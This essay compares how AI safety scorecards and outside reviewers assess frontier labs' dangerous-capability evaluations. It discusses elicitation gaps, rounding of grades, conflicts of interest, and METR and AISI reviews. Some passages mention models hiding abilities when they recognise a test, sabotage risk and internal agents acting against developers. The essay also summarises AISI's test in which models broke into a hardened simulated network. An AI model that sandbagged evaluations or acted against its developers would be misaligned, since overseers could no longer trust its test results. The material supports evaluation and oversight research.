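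The security claims were weaker. Anthropic said it was well protected against organized cybercrime groups, but its standard excluded insiders who had access, or could request access, to systems that process the model. Anthropic had added this exclusion just before it had to meet the standard. Stein-Perlman thought the exclusion undermined the claim, because many attackers can get in by hacking an insider. xAI claimed its security would keep out any motivated non-state attacker. Stein-Perlman found this very implausible, and xAI offered nothing to support it.

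### Do the 2026 system cards answer the complaints?

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 answers some of them. Anthropic concedes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It claims only that the model falls short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, and it holds this judgment "with some uncertainty".

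*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by the outside reviewers at MCNAIR, applied a test very like Stein-Perlman's and found that the public evidence supported the claim. Anthropic's argument rests mainly on sessions in which specialists probed the model and found that it lacked strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and a sound sense of its own reliability. These are plausibly what a rare expert contributes, so the results bear on the claim in a way that o3's test scores did not.

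The reviewers were less satisfied with the quality of the evidence. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In an automated test of designing RNA sequences, people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and an expert's time at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, but at those prices the ratio is six to fifteen. Either way, the model may have been capable of more than the test showed, which was also the complaint about elicitation in 2025. Anthropic had also disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological evidence, though it had given outsiders a near-final version to review for other risks.

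It is still hard to know what would change Anthropic's mind. Since February 2026 the company has relied less on fixed thresholds and more on overall judgments of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card. That model had already reached the top of many of Anthropic's tests. In June Anthropic called its finding that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. This is more candid than the 2025 reports, but outsiders will find it harder to dispute a judgment with no stated threshold than a number.

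Anthropic also still argues by comparison with its bigger models, though with better support than it had for Sonnet 4. It concluded that Sonnet 5 doesn't cross the threshold for automating AI research because, by its own account, the model did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. This reasoning holds because Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers, and METR's outside testing was consistent with that. The comparison for Opus 5 is weaker. Anthropic's chemical and biological assessment relies partly on the claim that Opus 5 poses no more risk than Mythos 5, so the doubt about Mythos 5 also applies to Opus 5.

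OpenAI has moved further from its 2025 position on cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level. The old complaint that OpenAI never said what score would indicate danger matters less now that the company has said the model is dangerous, and readers now need to know whether the safeguards are good enough.

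### After September 2025

Stein-Perlman stopped updating both sites in September 2025. The accompanying blog also ended that month, according to *AI Lab Watch*, its entry in Reletter's newsletter directory. The analysis stopped as companies were switching from claims about capabilities to claims about safeguards, which are harder to check.

Readers also lost someone who asked the same questions about every company's latest report and remembered the previous one. Anyone who had read only the Claude 4 report, for instance, could not tell that Anthropic had changed its position on LAB-Bench.

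Several people now do parts of this work. Zvi Mowshowitz reads the major system cards at length, and his *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* concentrates on what has changed in a document of more than 200 pages. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to see how transparent and verifiable they are. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) offers templates that anyone could use to examine a safety claim.

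In the widest comparison, *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 public claims by 12 model developers and found that outsiders could directly verify only 21% of them from the information released alongside. The sample included claims about performance and reliability as well as safety, and Chaudhury assessed whether a reader could check each claim, not whether the evidence supported it. MCNAIR's review is closest to Stein-Perlman's work, but it covers only one claim about one model. Nobody appears to have resumed the regular comparison across companies.

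## Why do the scorecards disagree, and how much depends on the graders?

All four scorecards put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Meta and xAI on evaluations. They differ mainly on where Google ranks and how far apart the companies are. The table shows the scores most closely tied to evaluations, except that SaferAI's score covers a company's whole safety framework.

| Score | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
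|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford index, Risks group (models of May 2025) | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| FLI index, Risk Assessment (December 2025) | B | B | C+ | D | D |
| FLI index, Risk Assessment (July 2026) | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| SaferAI, overall (December 2025) | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| AI Lab Watch, risk assessment (July 2025) | 44% | 32% | 29% | 1% | 1% |
| AI Lab Watch, sharing risk information (July 2025) | 35% | 32% | 13% | 0% | 28% |

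Leaving out the last row, Google and Meta are the only pair, of the ten possible among the five companies, whose order reverses between scorecards. Google is well ahead of Meta in the FLI and AI Lab Watch scorecards, level with it in the Stanford index, and one point behind it in SaferAI's. Other pairs sometimes tie. The last row fits this pattern less well because xAI ranks above both Google and Meta.

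### Dates and models

In July 2026 Google tied for FLI's highest grade in Risk Assessment, although it had earned only a third as many Risks points as Anthropic or OpenAI in the Stanford index. But the Stanford team scored Gemini 2.5, while FLI's July panel looked at Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) scorecard is a fairer comparison, because FLI stopped collecting evidence for it on November 8, 2025, before Gemini 3 Pro came out. That edition's panel gave Google a C+ and Anthropic and OpenAI a B each, so Google trailed them at FLI too. In July, all three got a C+, because Google's grade stayed the same while the other two fell.

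The scorecards disagree about Google and Meta even when the dates match. The two companies tied in the Stanford index, but in December FLI gave Google a C+ and Meta a D.

Grading a company a few weeks earlier or later can also change the result. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks when it came out in July 2025. xAI left these thresholds out of the final version in August, so only someone grading the draft could have found that the company had exceeded them.

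### What earns credit

Google and Meta each earned one of the Stanford index's five Risks points, for listing the risks they had considered. Google published its chemical and biological test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro too late to meet the Stanford standard. FLI's reviewers had no such deadline, so they could give credit for the tests themselves.

Scores also depend on how each scorecard divides its categories. Wan and colleagues put safeguards trained into the model in a separate group of five indicators, where Google earned two points and Meta none. Combining the two groups gives Google three points out of ten and Meta one, which is closer to FLI's view of them. FLI counts bug bounties toward Risk Assessment, but the Stanford team puts them under monitoring after release. The Stanford team gave OpenAI the point for its bug bounty but not Anthropic, which had not disclosed key terms of its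 program.

Meta's results look the most contradictory. SaferAI scored it slightly above Google, but AI Lab Watch gave it 0% for sharing risk information. Stelling and colleagues attribute their difference with AI Lab Watch to their own focus on written commitments. Meta scored 41%, the highest of any company, for committing to work out how its models could cause a catastrophe, and its framework includes concrete scenarios. Google's framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

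Stein-Perlman looked at what companies had disclosed, and Meta had published no technical report for Llama 4. A company can describe in detail how it will analyze danger and still tell the public almost nothing about a particular model. FLI's December panel also graded Meta low for information sharing, giving it a D- and Google and xAI a C, though that grade covers different things from AI Lab Watch's score.

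### Evidence that companies supply

FLI and the Stanford team both ask companies for unpublished information, so a company's score depends partly on whether it replies. When Meta began answering FLI's survey and xAI stopped, Meta's grade for Risk Assessment rose from D to D+ and xAI's fell from D to D-. The survey probably explains only part of this, since Meta also published a much longer safety report.

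Answering FLI's survey counts toward a company's grade in two ways. The answers give reviewers more evidence, and one of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether the company answered.

Cooperating with the graders doesn't guarantee a company a good score. Google wrote its own report for the Stanford index, but Wan and colleagues found that Google declined in the report to disclose information on 30 of the 100 indicators. It sometimes gave reasons, such as protecting trade secrets.

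### Weights

AI Lab Watch gave Google a higher overall score than OpenAI, 21% to 17%, although OpenAI did better in both of the categories in the table. Those two categories counted for 35% of the total and gave OpenAI a lead of a little over two points. Google outscored OpenAI by more than six points across the other five categories. A reader who cares mainly about evaluations would rank OpenAI above Google.

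Meta's lead over Google in SaferAI's ratings also depends on the weights. SaferAI counts its four dimensions equally. If it gave risk treatment double weight, Google would score about 22% and Meta 21%.

Nobody can do this kind of calculation for FLI's Risk Assessment grade, because FLI sets no weights.

### Different graders, same criteria

Comparing FLI's grades with SaferAI's is the best test of how much depends on the graders. Both graded companies' safety frameworks in December 2025, and their results were quite different even though FLI used SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators.

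| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, December 2025 | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| FLI, Safety Frameworks, December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D+ |
| FLI, Safety Frameworks, July 2026 | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |

SaferAI's raters put Google in a lower group with Meta, while FLI's panel put Google in the top group, a full letter above Meta. Differences in date and subject matter can't explain much of this disagreement. SaferAI's raters went through 65 criteria and marked companies down for words like "may", while FLI's reviewers gave an overall judgment. Google's reputation for safety research may also have influenced FLI's reviewers, though without their individual grades and reasons this is only a guess. By July 2026, after both companies had revised their frameworks, FLI's panel graded the two one step apart.

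The two groups also described xAI's framework differently. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) said it had "quantitative thresholds", but SaferAI scored xAI at 10% or less for quantifying its danger thresholds. Both could be right if FLI meant other numbers in the document, such as limits on how often a model may behave badly.

### One biology test under four methods

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 included TroubleshootingBench, which the Future of Life Institute summarized for its reviewers. The test has 156 questions, three on each of 52 laboratory protocols that experts wrote out. Twelve people with PhDs provided a human baseline, and the one at the 80th percentile, roughly the third best, scored 36.4%. OpenAI concluded from its biology tests as a whole that GPT-5.5 had "High" but not "Critical" capability.

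The table below illustrates how the four methods would treat this one test. The Stanford team has not scored GPT-5.5, AI Lab Watch stopped before the model's release, and FLI doesn't grade tests one by one.

| Scorecard | OpenAI runs the test and publishes the result | OpenAI runs it and publishes nothing | OpenAI promises the test in its framework but doesn't run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford index | Counts toward one point, which requires results for most of the risks OpenAI lists | No credit | No credit for evaluation |
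| FLI index | Evidence of testing for danger; each reviewer decides its value | No credit unless OpenAI mentions it in the survey | Possible credit for the framework, none for Risk Assessment |
| SaferAI ratings | No credit | No credit | Credit, especially if a set score would trigger safeguards |
| AI Lab Watch | Credit for testing; the companion site checks whether the result supports OpenAI's claim | Little or no credit, and no public support for the claim | Little or no credit |

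The expert baseline is probably the most useful part of this test because it gives readers something to compare the model with. But OpenAI could get the same credit in the Stanford index for a test with no human comparison. Releasing the questions wouldn't get OpenAI the point for reproducibility either, unless it also released the code and prompts for its other risk tests.

An FLI reviewer might value the expert baseline highly, but it wouldn't count as a human uplift trial because the experts and the model answer the questions separately. The comparison shows whether the model answers questions about failed experiments better than an expert does, but it can't show how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory.

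Using Stein-Perlman's method, a reviewer would then ask what the result proves. A high score would support OpenAI's decision to treat the model as "High", but it would do little to show that the model was below "Critical". For that, OpenAI relied on other tests, involving laboratory automation and biological design. FLI's summary gives the experts' 36.4% but not GPT-5.5's own score, so the reviewer would have to open the system card even to start on this question.

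SaferAI's raters would ignore the test entirely. If OpenAI dropped it tomorrow without changing its framework, its SaferAI rating would stay the same.

### Would a second grader give the same score?

The Stanford team has published the best evidence on how much scores depend on the graders. Wan and colleagues report that the two scorers disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, an agreement rate of 89.4%. Agreement was about 85% in both earlier editions, so the more detailed standards used in 2025 may have helped.

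Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Before companies responded to their provisional scores, the average total was about 31 out of 100. Two people who awarded points at random at that rate would agree about 57% of the time. By this rough calculation, the scorers got about three quarters of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Statisticians call this measure Cohen's kappa and usually regard 0.75 as substantial agreement.

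The 138 disagreements average about 11 per company and would have partly canceled out in a company's total. But the Risks group has only five indicators, so a single changed decision, which could result from how a scorer reads the word "most", moves a company's score there by 20 percentage points, for example from 60% to 40%.

Companies' responses changed the scores more than disagreements between scorers did. On average, companies clarified or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points, while AI21 Labs gained 19. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI finished with between 35 and 46 points, so an average gain could take a company from the bottom of that group almost to the top. Companies were often supplying new information, so these gains don't mean that the scorers were careless.

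SaferAI has no comparable agreement rate because its two initial raters scored different dimensions. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about whether a commitment deserves a score of, say, 25% or 50%.

Such a disagreement usually changes a company's overall rating by less than half a point. The criterion on pausing has more weight, so a one-step change there moves the rating by about 0.8 points. Meta's lead over Google is about the same size, so one rater's change of mind about one promise could erase it. Anthropic and OpenAI lead both companies by more than ten points, which makes their lead much less vulnerable to such a change.

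The Future of Life Institute (FLI) doesn't reveal how much its reviewers disagree, but their comments show that they sometimes do. On governance, FLI reports that some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that no whistleblower cases had come to light at these companies. Evidence is also often missing in Risk Assessment, where a strict reviewer might treat the gap as a failure and a lenient one might treat it as unknown.

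Confidential grades may protect reviewers from pressure by companies. FLI could still publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming the reviewers who gave them. Readers could then see whether a C+ was a consensus or the average of an A and an F.

### FLI's letter grades

FLI converts numbers to letters on the American grade-point scale, where a C is 2.0, a C+ is 2.3 and a B- is 2.7. It appears to round down, since all 17 overall scores in its last two editions fit that rule. For example, OpenAI's 2.28 became a C although it was only 0.02 short of a C+. The last column shows the grades companies would get if FLI rounded to the nearest letter.

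| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Published letter, July 2026 | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

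Rounding down is legitimate and fits the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) description of the scale as a set of grade boundaries, but it affects the headlines. FLI reported that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. If it had rounded to the nearest letter, only Mistral would have failed.

The letter grades also give a misleading picture of change. OpenAI's overall score fell by 0.03 between the two editions, and its grade dropped from C+ to C. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, but its grade stayed the same. Assuming each domain had four to seven reviewers, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if two or three reviewers in one domain had each graded it one step higher.

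A change of reviewers could easily have a larger effect than that. If all seven reviewers graded every domain and FLI replaced one with someone who always graded a full letter lower, every company's score would fall by about 0.14, twice Google DeepMind's actual decline. FLI changed its panel between the editions and added two indicators on current harms, so the small declines at the top are weak evidence that those companies got worse. The falls of about half a point at xAI and DeepSeek are harder to explain this way.

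Averaging the published domain letters doesn't reproduce FLI's overall scores. For OpenAI, it gives 2.10 instead of 2.28, presumably because FLI rounds the domain grades down too.

### Errors in the reports

FLI's July report gives OpenAI an overall grade of C in its tables and C+ in its text, with the same score of 2.28 in both places. It introduces a list of nine companies as "the eight companies". It mentions the 2023 and 2024 editions of the Stanford index but not the 2025 edition, which had been available for about seven months.

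These slips don't affect the grades. More seriously, FLI's summary of Risk Assessment leaves out Meta's answer about outside testing and internal use. The reviewers had the full evidence sheets when they graded, so a reader who sees only the summary may know less than they did.

The other groups make mistakes too. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's total as both 46 and 43, and Meta's as both 31 and 28. The higher figures are almost certainly right, since they produce the published average of 40.69.

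SaferAI seems to have corrected a larger error. Stelling and colleagues originally calculated that a company copying all its peers' best practices would score 28% for risk analysis and evaluation and 51% overall. Their 2026 revision gives 39% and 54%. The old 28% matched OpenAI's score, so they had probably used the best single company's score instead of combining the best practices. The companies' ratings didn't change, but better thresholds now look more achievable.

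### Conflicts of interest

FLI campaigns on AI policy, and two of its indicators, on the superintelligence statement and on safety legislation, reward companies for taking positions it favors. Both indicators are in the information sharing domain, so they should have little influence on the Risk Assessment grades.

FLI's president, Max Tegmark, signed a November 2026 statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Four months earlier, FLI had ranked Anthropic first in its index. The two positions are compatible, because a company can rank first with a C+ and still not be safe enough. The ranking is some evidence that FLI's staff don't tilt the index against companies its president criticizes. A tendency to grade the whole industry harshly would be harder to detect.

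The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) main safeguard is that outside experts assign the grades. FLI says it chose them for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", used the same search methods for every company, and published the evidence the experts saw. It prints their biographies but no individual conflict statements. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Another, David Krueger, was a founding research director at the UK's AI Security Institute, whose tests count as evidence for Anthropic and OpenAI. These roles don't imply a financial interest, but they could affect how the reviewers see the companies.

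The Stanford team discloses more about its members, including that Kevin Klyman started a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say that all scores were final by then, that Klyman took no further part and that a colleague, Rishi Bommasani, reviewed his contributions. Their timeline puts the final stage of scoring between September and December, but that stage also included writing and releasing the paper, so the scores could still have been final by October. Google received only one point in the Risks group, which doesn't suggest favoritism.

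The paper lists other ties. Shayne Longpre was an intern at Google in 2022 and 2024, Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until 2020, and Percy Liang consulted for Microsoft and cofounded an AI company. The team's other safeguards are its second scorer, its outside reviewers and advisory board, and the chance it gives companies to challenge their scores. Companies have no reason to challenge a point in their favor, so these challenges are more likely to correct unfair zeros than overly generous points.

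SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, and it publishes its reasons for every score, so a skeptical reader can check whether it graded G42 leniently. Stein-Perlman had no funding to protect at AI Lab Watch, but readers had to trust one person's judgment about what mattered.

### Shared evidence

Anthropic leads several scorecards, but the groups use each other's work, so these results aren't independent confirmation. Three of FLI's six domains include material from another scorecard or its publisher: SaferAI's material on frameworks, AI Lab Watch's record of safety research, and benchmarks from the Stanford center that runs the transparency index. SaferAI, in turn, cites AI Lab Watch for the comparison between Grok 4 and xAI's draft thresholds.

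Some scorecards are also linked to the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Bommasani, who leads the Stanford index, helped write the code. FLI shows its reviewers parts of it as a reference, and Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble some of its provisions. If the code overemphasizes something, several scorecards may do the same.

The scorecards are also connected through xAI, one of the companies they grade. Wan and colleagues thank Dan Hendrycks as one of their contacts at xAI. Hendrycks also coauthored the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, which supplies some of FLI's benchmark results for xAI and its competitors. In FLI's last two editions, xAI failed the domain that uses those results, so the connection doesn't seem to have helped it.

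The Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses none of this borrowed material in its Risk Assessment domain, so its agreement with the others is stronger evidence on evaluations than on frameworks. But FLI and the Stanford team still depend heavily on what companies write about their own tests. FLI says it can't verify companies' claims independently and has to assume that official reports are truthful. If OpenAI misreported a test in a system card, both groups could give it credit for the same false result.

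## Can an outside grader tell a rigorous evaluation from a well-described one?

Someone who grades documents can spot a report that leaves out basic details. It is much harder to tell whether a detailed report describes a good test, because most of what makes a test good happens before anyone writes it up. Stricter reporting standards help, and so does giving outsiders access to a company's internal evidence or to the model itself.

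### From the test to the grade

A company decides which tests to run, which results to keep and what to publish, and only then does a grader see anything.

A grader can at least notice that a system card has no section on cyberattacks, but smaller omissions are harder to see. If a company runs ten biology tests and publishes only the seven that make its model look least dangerous, the report may still seem complete.

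Graders also can't see most of the effort testers put in. A sentence like "We gave the model tools and tried several prompts" could describe a month of work by specialists or an afternoon of work by one engineer. Stein-Perlman could question Anthropic's score for Sonnet 3.6 on AI research tasks only because METR had published a much higher one, and most tests have no second score to compare.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. It could hide an ability, or follow rules that it would break in ordinary use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) includes Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests among its examples of misleading safety evidence. Volkswagen cheated deliberately, but an AI company might not know that its model was behaving unusually well, and so could honestly report a wrong result.

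After testing, the company chooses which results count. On ordinary benchmarks, where a high score helps sell a model, companies have sometimes tested several variants of a model to get a better result. McCaslin and colleagues warn that similar problems could arise in safety testing, where companies would be tempted to keep the lowest score.

The published results may also come from a different version of the model. The Last Ones, a test from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview ten tries, and the model completed the attack in three of them. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often. With so few attempts, luck could explain the difference, but the later version also solved a second simulation that no earlier model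 had solved. Readers of a report that gave only the name "Mythos Preview" could not tell which version had been tested.

Safeguards create a similar problem, because a company may test them well and then not use them everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered contractors' chats that had run without the company's bioweapon filters.

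An outside grader has to take a company's word for most of its evaluation process. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls its inability to verify companies' claims a significant limitation, given how much is at stake. It also says that because companies control what they disclose, it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. FLI therefore chose indicators with meaningful public evidence and left out some important practices, such as how much a company invests in protecting its models from theft.

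### Two companies and one threshold

Suppose two companies have equally capable models and use the same test of 100 hacking tasks. Both have promised to add safeguards if a model solves 50% of the tasks. Company A's testers work hard to bring out the model's abilities, while Company B's make little effort. Each company publishes an equally detailed report, with its score, its threshold, a sample task and a short description of its methods.

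| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's real ability | Same | Same |
| Testing | Thorough | Weak |
| Published score | 60% | 20% |
| Result against the 50% threshold | Above | Below |
| Credit for disclosure | Same | Same |
| What the company does next | Adds safeguards | Releases the model as planned |

A gap this large is realistic. Extra attempts alone can produce it, as with OpenAI's pass@12 scores. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Extra attempts usually help less than this because real tasks vary in difficulty, but Company A could make up the difference with better tools and prompts.

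The Stanford index would treat the companies alike because both published a measured result and a threshold, and SaferAI's ratings would too because both made the same promise. Company B's model is the greater risk to the public, since it is just as capable and has fewer safeguards. But a reader who looked at the results might prefer Company B, because its model appears to be well below the danger level.

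FLI's reviewers could do better if they noticed the difference in elicitation. But FLI's grading scale also counts how dangerous the model is, so a reviewer who followed it closely might mark Company A down for what it found.

A margin of error wouldn't help much. For a score of 20% on 100 tasks, the usual 95% margin is about eight points, so Company B could report 12% to 28% and still appear safe. That range accounts for luck in the choice of tasks, but not for testers who didn't try hard enough.

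A low score doesn't necessarily mean weak testing either, because a third company might also get 20% by thoroughly testing a much less capable model. To distinguish that company from Company B, a reader would need to know how many attempts each model got, which tools it had and whether more effort still raised the score.

### Do good grades make companies look safe?

One criticism of safety grades is that they can help with "safety-washing", in which a company uses a reputation for safety to sell a product that is not much safer than its rivals. The Future of Life Institute reports that its own review panel made a similar complaint about companies' narrow definitions of danger, which let them present their products as safer than alternatives even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

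A scorecard could make this easier. A company could advertise that it came first in a safety index without mentioning that its grade was a C+. IBM could truthfully say it got full marks for risk in the Stanford index, and few customers would find out that its list of risks left out biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The best defense of a disclosure index is that it measures something outsiders need before they can examine a company's safety, and does not claim to measure safety itself. Wan and colleagues describe transparency as necessary for holding companies accountable and reducing harm, but they don't say it is enough. They also say that published evaluations are of limited value to outsiders because companies reveal too little about their methods. If Company B published nothing, outsiders could not ask how it got its 20%.

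This is a good defense of the Stanford index, which has "transparency" in its name, but a weaker one of FLI's "AI Safety Index", which gives school-style grades. FLI's low grades protect it from the charge, since a C+ is hard to boast about and FLI says that even the strongest companies are far from adequate. The defense also assumes that someone will use the disclosures. Since AI Lab Watch stopped, no one has regularly compared companies' claims with their results, so a company could now get credit for openness without anyone checking what it disclosed.

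### Reports detailed enough to judge a test

The STREAM checklist has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, and it would give readers much of what they need to tell Company A from Company B. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

To get full credit for elicitation and results, a company has to say exactly which version of the model it tested and which safeguards were on, and describe in detail how it drew out the model's abilities. It also has to say how many times it ran the test and report results under other conditions, such as with different tools. Company B would have to reveal that it gave its model one attempt at each task, and an expert would see that 20% was probably too low.

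Another criterion is whether the company says which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before running the test. Readers who know these scores in advance can hold the company to them. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which human novices score 60%. The test is much easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% very likely lacks expert-level skill. A higher score is only slight evidence that the model has the skill, so the company should test further.

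Companies also have to say what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed. The time staff had matters because companies often finish their reports under commercial pressure, and a team that gets results two days before launch has little chance to investigate a surprising one.

A company loses no credit for leaving out details that are too dangerous to publish if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms in the report what it saw. This is fairer than the Stanford index's reproducibility rule, which makes no such exception.

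McCaslin and colleagues state that the checklist grades only the reporting. A company can meet every criterion with a badly flawed test, as long as an expert could find the flaws from its report. The favorable verdict in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* is therefore about how much readers could learn about the tests, not whether the tests were good.

The checklist also does little about missing tests. Most of its criteria apply to each published evaluation separately, so a company could leave out an alarming one and still score well on the rest. A grader also can't use it to check whether a company's description of its testing is true. The first version doesn't fully cover human uplift trials or sessions in which experts probe a model, though these may reveal more about real danger than a benchmark.

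### Reviewers who see internal evidence

Outside reviewers can check some of what a company leaves out of its public documents. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion, although METR agreed with it.

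Most of Anthropic's automated tests of Opus 4.6's ability to work on its own had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

METR saw the survey questions, an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring of its own research speed, and details of how the company followed up with employees. It also drew on material from an earlier review, including passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of a different report.

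This access revealed several problems with the survey. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%". If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could do the job, the survey would have recorded 16 answers of "unlikely". The survey's introduction told employees that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. The key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged lower estimates.

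Five employees at first gave answers other than "unlikely". After contacting them, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly said so. In its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue, because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had already disclosed that it followed up with five people. But METR learned about the missing answer only from private correspondence, so a grader working from the public documents could not have found the mistake.

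METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's original report. It had tested the model itself, and months of public use had produced no credible reports that Opus 4.6 was automating an important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report. A company can therefore reach the right conclusion about its model through a poor argument, and a grade based on either the conclusion or the amount of disclosure would miss the flaws in that argument.

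METR's review was itself limited and slow. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could not fully check whether Anthropic had pressured the five employees, though it found no reason to think so. It did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic shared the extra material on March 6, and METR published its review on May 8. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

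Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. It did not use the veto or remove anything from the review. It let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so it would have looked suspicious if the review had never appeared. Even so, a veto gives reviewers a reason to soften their criticism. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information.

METR had already reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk that the same model would sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rated the evidence in that report more favorably, as generally clear. METR published both reviews before FLI stopped collecting evidence in June, but FLI's grading sheet still has "Not Mentioned" for independent review at Anthropic. FLI may have wanted reviews of individual tests rather than of risk reports, or it may have missed METR's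 reviews.

Anthropic's next risk report shows how much a review depends on who does it. According to The Next Web, the company gave Mythos 5, one of its own models, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft had misrepresented or omitted anything. The model finished in 24 minutes. It was not independent, and its review begins by acknowledging the conflict of interest. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, could have asked for an outside review but had not.

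### Outsiders who test the model themselves

An outside tester can run its own tests instead of relying on the company's results. If one organization tested the models from Company A and Company B with the same tools and effort, it should get about the same score for both, which would make Company B's weak testing obvious.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw written reasoning. It studied whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Scorecards have very little evidence about this internal use. Reading a model's reasoning may also show that it suspects a test, although a model could suspect one without writing it down. The four companies also had the four highest grades for risk assessment in FLI's July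 index, so the report added nothing about the companies that disclose least.

AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security, without planting a route for an attacker to find. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

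The models began with a connection to the network but no login details. They had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give them control of the research department's Windows computers. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes how the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168.

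A weaker test could easily have produced a reassuring result. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of the runs used that many or more. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million tokens, it would have recorded failures in at least half of them, unless the model had used fewer tokens under the limit. A company that published such a result without mentioning the limit would have made the model look much less capable than it was.

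Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level. Graders normally have to take such a statement on trust, but in this test a government body with no product to sell found strong evidence supporting OpenAI's assessment.

It is not proof, because OpenAI's definition involves many well-protected real-world systems, while AISI used one simulated network. No security staff defended the network, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords because it worked poorly in the simulation. A mistake in the router settings let the models reach protected computers without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was also small and lacked the cloud services that most real companies use.

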